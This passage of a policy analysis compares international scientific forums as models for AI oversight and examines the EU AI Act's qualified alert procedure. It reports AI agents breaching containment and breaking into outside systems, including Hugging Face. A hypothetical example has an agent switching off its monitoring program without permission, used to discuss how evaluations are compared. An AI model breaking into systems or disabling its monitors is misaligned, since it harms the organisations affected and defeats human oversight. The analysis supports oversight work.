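| OECD Hiroshima reports | Companies answer a questionnaire | Nobody checks accuracy | Excluded | The OECD | Nothing | Yearly | Changes to the questionnaire |
| EU scientific panel | Members send alerts; companies answer Commission requests | The panel and the AI Office | A few members get restricted access | A majority of the panel, for alerts | Decide within two weeks whether to act | Whenever needed | The AI Office requests tasks |
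| IPCC and climate talks | Authors assess research; any expert can send them evidence | Expert and government reviewers | Authors need copies of unpublished work | Governments, line by line | Nothing; governments may just "note" it | Several years | Treaty bodies request reports |
| Ozone treaty | Countries report production; networks measure the air | Scientists compare the two | Air samples need no access to factories | The expert panels | Review controls at least every four years | Yearly data, four-year assessments | Formal decisions commission studies |
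| Codex | Companies and others send full studies | JECFA | Experts can use confidential studies | JECFA | Accept, return, decline or change the limit | One data call at a time | Concern forms |
| Nuclear test ban | Stations send recordings | The Vienna centre and national experts | States keep their own intelligence | Each state reaches its own verdict | Nothing automatic | Continuous | States set the original experts' mandate |

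The forums are most alike in who makes the final decisions on the synthesis. Experts or staff usually do, and only the IPCC requires governments to approve the wording. The forums differ most in how they handle confidential information and in what must happen after evidence is submitted.

### Secrets

The OECD's Hiroshima reports exclude confidential material, while JECFA, the expert committee that serves Codex, can use it. The ozone scientists could sample the air, so they didn't need companies' confidential data.

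An AI forum could keep tests of released models public, since outsiders can repeat them. For internal logs and unreleased models, it would need rules closer to JECFA's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets some for the EU's own scientific panel. The rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, can ask the Commission to request a company's unpublished documents if at least a third of the panel agrees. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, then has two weeks to decide whether to make the request, taking account of the company's trade secrets.

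Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors (normally two) can read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. If the 60-member panel voted on a finding that depended on those documents, 57 members might have to rely on their three colleagues' description. That weakens the vote, but letting all 60 members read the documents would make the company's secrets much harder to protect.

Experts with access to a company's documents can check its calculations, but they can't tell from the documents whether someone else would get the same result. Another team has to run the test to find out, and the forum has to decide which teams are competent and independent enough. The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the outcome as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

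### The EU's qualified alert

Most of the policy tracks are free to do very little with the evidence they receive. Governments that disliked the IPCC's report on 1.5°C would agree only to note it. The UN Dialogue only has to give the Panel time to speak, while the EU's AI Act has a stronger rule.

Article 90 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if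 its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

An alert must include a contact point at the company, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else it considers relevant. JECFA demands much more, including data on each animal. The panel could send an alert after seeing a handful of worrying runs, without seeing any logs. The low standard makes sense because an alert only opens an inquiry, whereas JECFA's evaluation supports a limit that may last for decades.

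Panel members can start preparing an alert without being asked. If at least three of them want to hear from companies or other outsiders first, the chair can ask for a hearing, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. A majority of the panel then has to vote for the alert, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office has two weeks to open an inquiry or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it.

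Before taking any measure, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk, which would require the company to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and meet cybersecurity requirements.

An alert therefore forces the AI Office to make a decision, but the Office may decide not to act. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses one of the panel's requests for documents, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation also does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish. Officials could therefore ignore the panel with less embarrassment than the governments that refused to welcome the IPCC's report at a public conference.

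The EU panel is better protected from company influence than the UN's. Its members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. The panel is less clearly separate from the AI Office, which runs its secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names Alessandro Abate as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists him as a member. The page also lists Yoshua Bengio, so the panel is not fully independent of the UN Panel or the International AI Safety Report either.

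### Enforcement without an alert

The panel does not appear to have sent an alert so far. The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, before its own investigative powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months of that year-long period (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

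The AI Office then acted on its own, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, after its powers took effect on 2 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

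The panel contributed to this inquiry without issuing an alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October and has since supplied questions for the AI Office's requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

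An alert would have added little here because the AI Office already wanted to investigate. It would matter more if the AI Office preferred not to investigate a company, which has not happened yet.

The scope of the AI Act is also disputed. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption covers testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so if the lawyers are right, the panel could send an accurate alert about a similar incident and the AI Office might have no power to follow it up. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that the companies' own duty to report incidents covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones.

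The first formal cases, which may test these limits, could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg story that Faisal (2026) summarises in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The UN could copy the alert procedure, but it has no equivalent of the AI Office to receive the alerts. Unless the UN gained new powers over companies, an alert could at most oblige governments to discuss the finding and publish a reply.

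### When two institutes disagree

Submissions, including alerts, are harder to handle when two competent teams get different results. Suppose two government institutes test the same AI agent on office tasks and count the runs in which it switches off a monitoring program without permission. The first sees this in 18 of 200 runs, or 9%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. The second sees it in 4 of 200 runs, or 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%.

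Chance is an unlikely explanation. The institutes saw the behaviour 22 times in total, split 18 to 4. If it were equally common in both tests, each case would be equally likely to come from either institute, like a fair coin toss. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then occur about once in 230 tries. An exact calculation that allows for the 200 runs at each institute gives about one in 300.

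That calculation treats each run as independent, which may be wrong. Suppose each institute used its own 20 tasks and ran each one ten times. Some tasks may tempt the agent much more than others, so ten runs of one task tell us less than single runs of ten tasks. If outcomes on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of runs at each institute would be:

200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54

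A gap as large as 9% versus 2% would then arise by chance about 11% of the time. A forum needs to know how many different tasks each institute used before it can rule out chance.

It also needs to know what else the institutes measured. If they compared 30 unrelated behaviours and reported only the largest gap, they would have about a 10% chance of finding a gap this large even if the agent behaved identically in both tests.

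If chance still looks unlikely after these checks, something differed between the tests. To find it, reviewers would need each institute to disclose:

- the exact model version, and whether the company's safety filters were on
- the scaffold, the tools and the agent's permissions, including how it could reach the monitoring program
- the full prompts, the source of the tasks and the number of runs per task
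- the temperature and any limits on time or length
- the written definition of the behaviour, who or what graded the runs, and how often graders agreed
- any runs the institute discarded, and why
- the logs of all 200 runs, in confidence if necessary

The easiest check is for each institute to grade the other's logs without seeing the original grades, because this needs no new runs. If the second institute found the behaviour in four of its runs and the first finds it in 15 of the same runs, most of the gap comes from how they defined the behaviour. The first may have counted agents that briefly paused the monitor, while the second counted only permanent shutdowns.

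If the grades agree, each institute should run the other's test unchanged. If the first institute's set-up produces about 9% in both laboratories, the cause is in the set-up, and the institutes can look for it by changing one item at a time, starting with the scaffold or the permissions. If the laboratories still get different results with the same set-up, they should suspect a difference neither wrote down, such as the company serving them different versions of the model.

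Each of these comparisons needs about 165 runs per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 2%. Five would take about 1,650 runs, and the model might be obsolete by the time the institutes finished.

A forum could responsibly tell governments that two institutes saw the agent switch off its monitor, in 9% of runs in one test and 2% in the other, and that the institutes don't yet know why the rates differ. It should not average the rates to 5.5%, because neither test produced that rate, or present either result as the rate in ordinary offices.

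Both institutes saw the behaviour, so a delegate would also be wrong to say that the results cancel out. A cautious government could restrict the agent's permissions straight away and relax them later. The policy track would have to decide whether 2% is already too much, and the forum would help by reporting both figures instead of choosing one.

### How each track limits the other

Governments exert much of their influence by writing the mandate, before anyone submits evidence. UN member states confined the Panel to existing research on non-military AI, so it had no mandate to run a new test of why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. Companies can restrict an inquiry in the same way, as OpenAI did when it agreed on METR's seven questions.

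A forum's rules can exclude data as well as topics, as the OECD's ban on confidential information does. Excluding data also keeps out the findings that depend on it, without anyone having to suppress them.

Evidence limits the policy track by making some claims harder to defend. After scientists published measurements of CFC-11, a government could hardly deny that emissions had risen, though it could still dispute the size or source of the increase. At the climate stocktake in Dubai, ministers rewrote the finding on fossil fuels but kept the figures for emission cuts.

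The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach had a similar but smaller effect. Delegates can no longer claim that AI agents have never broken into an outside organisation without a human directing each step, though they can still say such break-ins are rare, because nobody has a reliable rate.

When findings are hard to dispute, governments also have a reason to fight earlier, over who produces the evidence and when, as they have over the timetable for the IPCC's next assessment. The EU argued in a statement (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*) that the first UN Dialogue would have to base its discussions on a "credible, independent scientific baseline". The more governments treat the Panel's reports as that baseline, the more they have to gain from influencing its membership, funding and schedule.

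An AI panel could reduce this pressure by leaving the verdict to each state, as the test-ban treaty does. It would report how AI agents behaved but not whether a company had broken a rule. However, countries without their own experts would again be at a disadvantage.

### Oxford's plan

Researchers at Oxford proposed a more elaborate UN panel in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the resolution (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). Their panel would have four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and its use for the UN's development goals.

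Each group would publish regular reports, update them every six months, and issue extra reports on urgent subjects. It could release a report as a draft once two-thirds of its members approved, without waiting for the panel's central committee of experts to finish the final version. Governments would then see new findings months before the annual report. The central committee's norm would be to include every credible position, so that readers could see where experts disagreed.

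Faster publication would leave less time for checking. A group could publish a mistaken preliminary finding, and journalists would probably give it more attention than the correction. The experts would also have other jobs, and four groups each writing two documents a year would produce eight, besides the annual report and anything urgent. Limiting each update to what had changed since the previous report would reduce the workload.

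Under the plan, an advisory council of 40 member states could have revised the experts' wording by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues argued that governments would publicise and use a report more if they had supported it. A change would have needed 27 votes, so a few governments could not have deleted a chart by withholding consent, as happened at the IPCC's meeting in Berlin.

Twenty-seven governments could overrule the scientists on a matter of fact, which the IPCC's authors can in practice prevent. The council would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report, so fourteen states could refuse to approve an accurate report until the others agreed to soften it.

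A separate council of AI companies would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on the draft annual report. Morse and colleagues expected companies to share more if the meetings were regular. The council could add a footnote only if all its members agreed, and a matching council for civil society would have the same right. Each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, but the central committee could not include any.

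The companies would see criticism of their products before the public did, and they would have no duty to bring data. They could use the meetings to argue about wording while keeping their test results private. Publishing the companies' comments and a record of each meeting would help, and the EU's rule on publishing hearings offers a model. A stricter version would let a company comment on a finding only if it supplied the logs needed to check that finding.

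### Other designs

The AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden suggested giving the UN's Panel a wider role. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum et al., 2025) called for rapid briefings on urgent developments, unsolicited advice, and data-sharing agreements with governments. It also called for hearings and "feedback loops" between the Panel and the Dialogue. The final resolution provides for the briefings but not for the data-sharing agreements or the feedback loops.

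Agreements with governments would help less than they appear to, because companies hold most of the relevant data. The submission also asked the Panel to audit safety frameworks, judge how well the Dialogue's policies work, and resolve disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination. Those tasks would make it much harder for the Panel to remain non-prescriptive. A government that lost a dispute before the Panel would have a reason to distrust its next scientific report, even if different members had written it.

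A simpler reform would be to tell contributors what happened to their evidence. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* notes that people who contributed to the Global Digital Compact saw little sign that their input had affected the negotiations. It recommends that the Dialogue explain how contributions shape its outcomes. This would take staff time, which is scarce at a UN office that relies heavily on voluntary funding. If each of the 1,532 submissions to the first Dialogue took half an hour to read and answer, one person would need about 19 weeks. Grouping similar submissions and publishing one answer to each group would be quicker, but contributors with unusual evidence might get a generic reply.

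Finland and Norway have proposed a new international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed the initiative, according to a POLITICO story that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU supports the proposal. Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Supporters of a monitoring body can argue that incidents cross borders and that no national regulator sees enough of them.

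Either body would depend on information about American companies, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI. Without American cooperation, a monitoring body could still collect incident reports from the countries where victims live, much as the ozone scientists measured Chinese emissions from South Korea. It would learn about harm after it occurred, but very little about failures inside a laboratory. Uuk reports that EU leaders hope for more cooperation after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said progress will take time.

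The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain support Canada's idea in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes. They point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Hiroshima reports have no such check. But checking an evaluation properly means rerunning it on the same version of the model. OpenAI has deactivated the model that accounted for most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The EU would therefore need a rule requiring companies to keep a model and its logs available after a serious incident, as well as staff who can run the tests.
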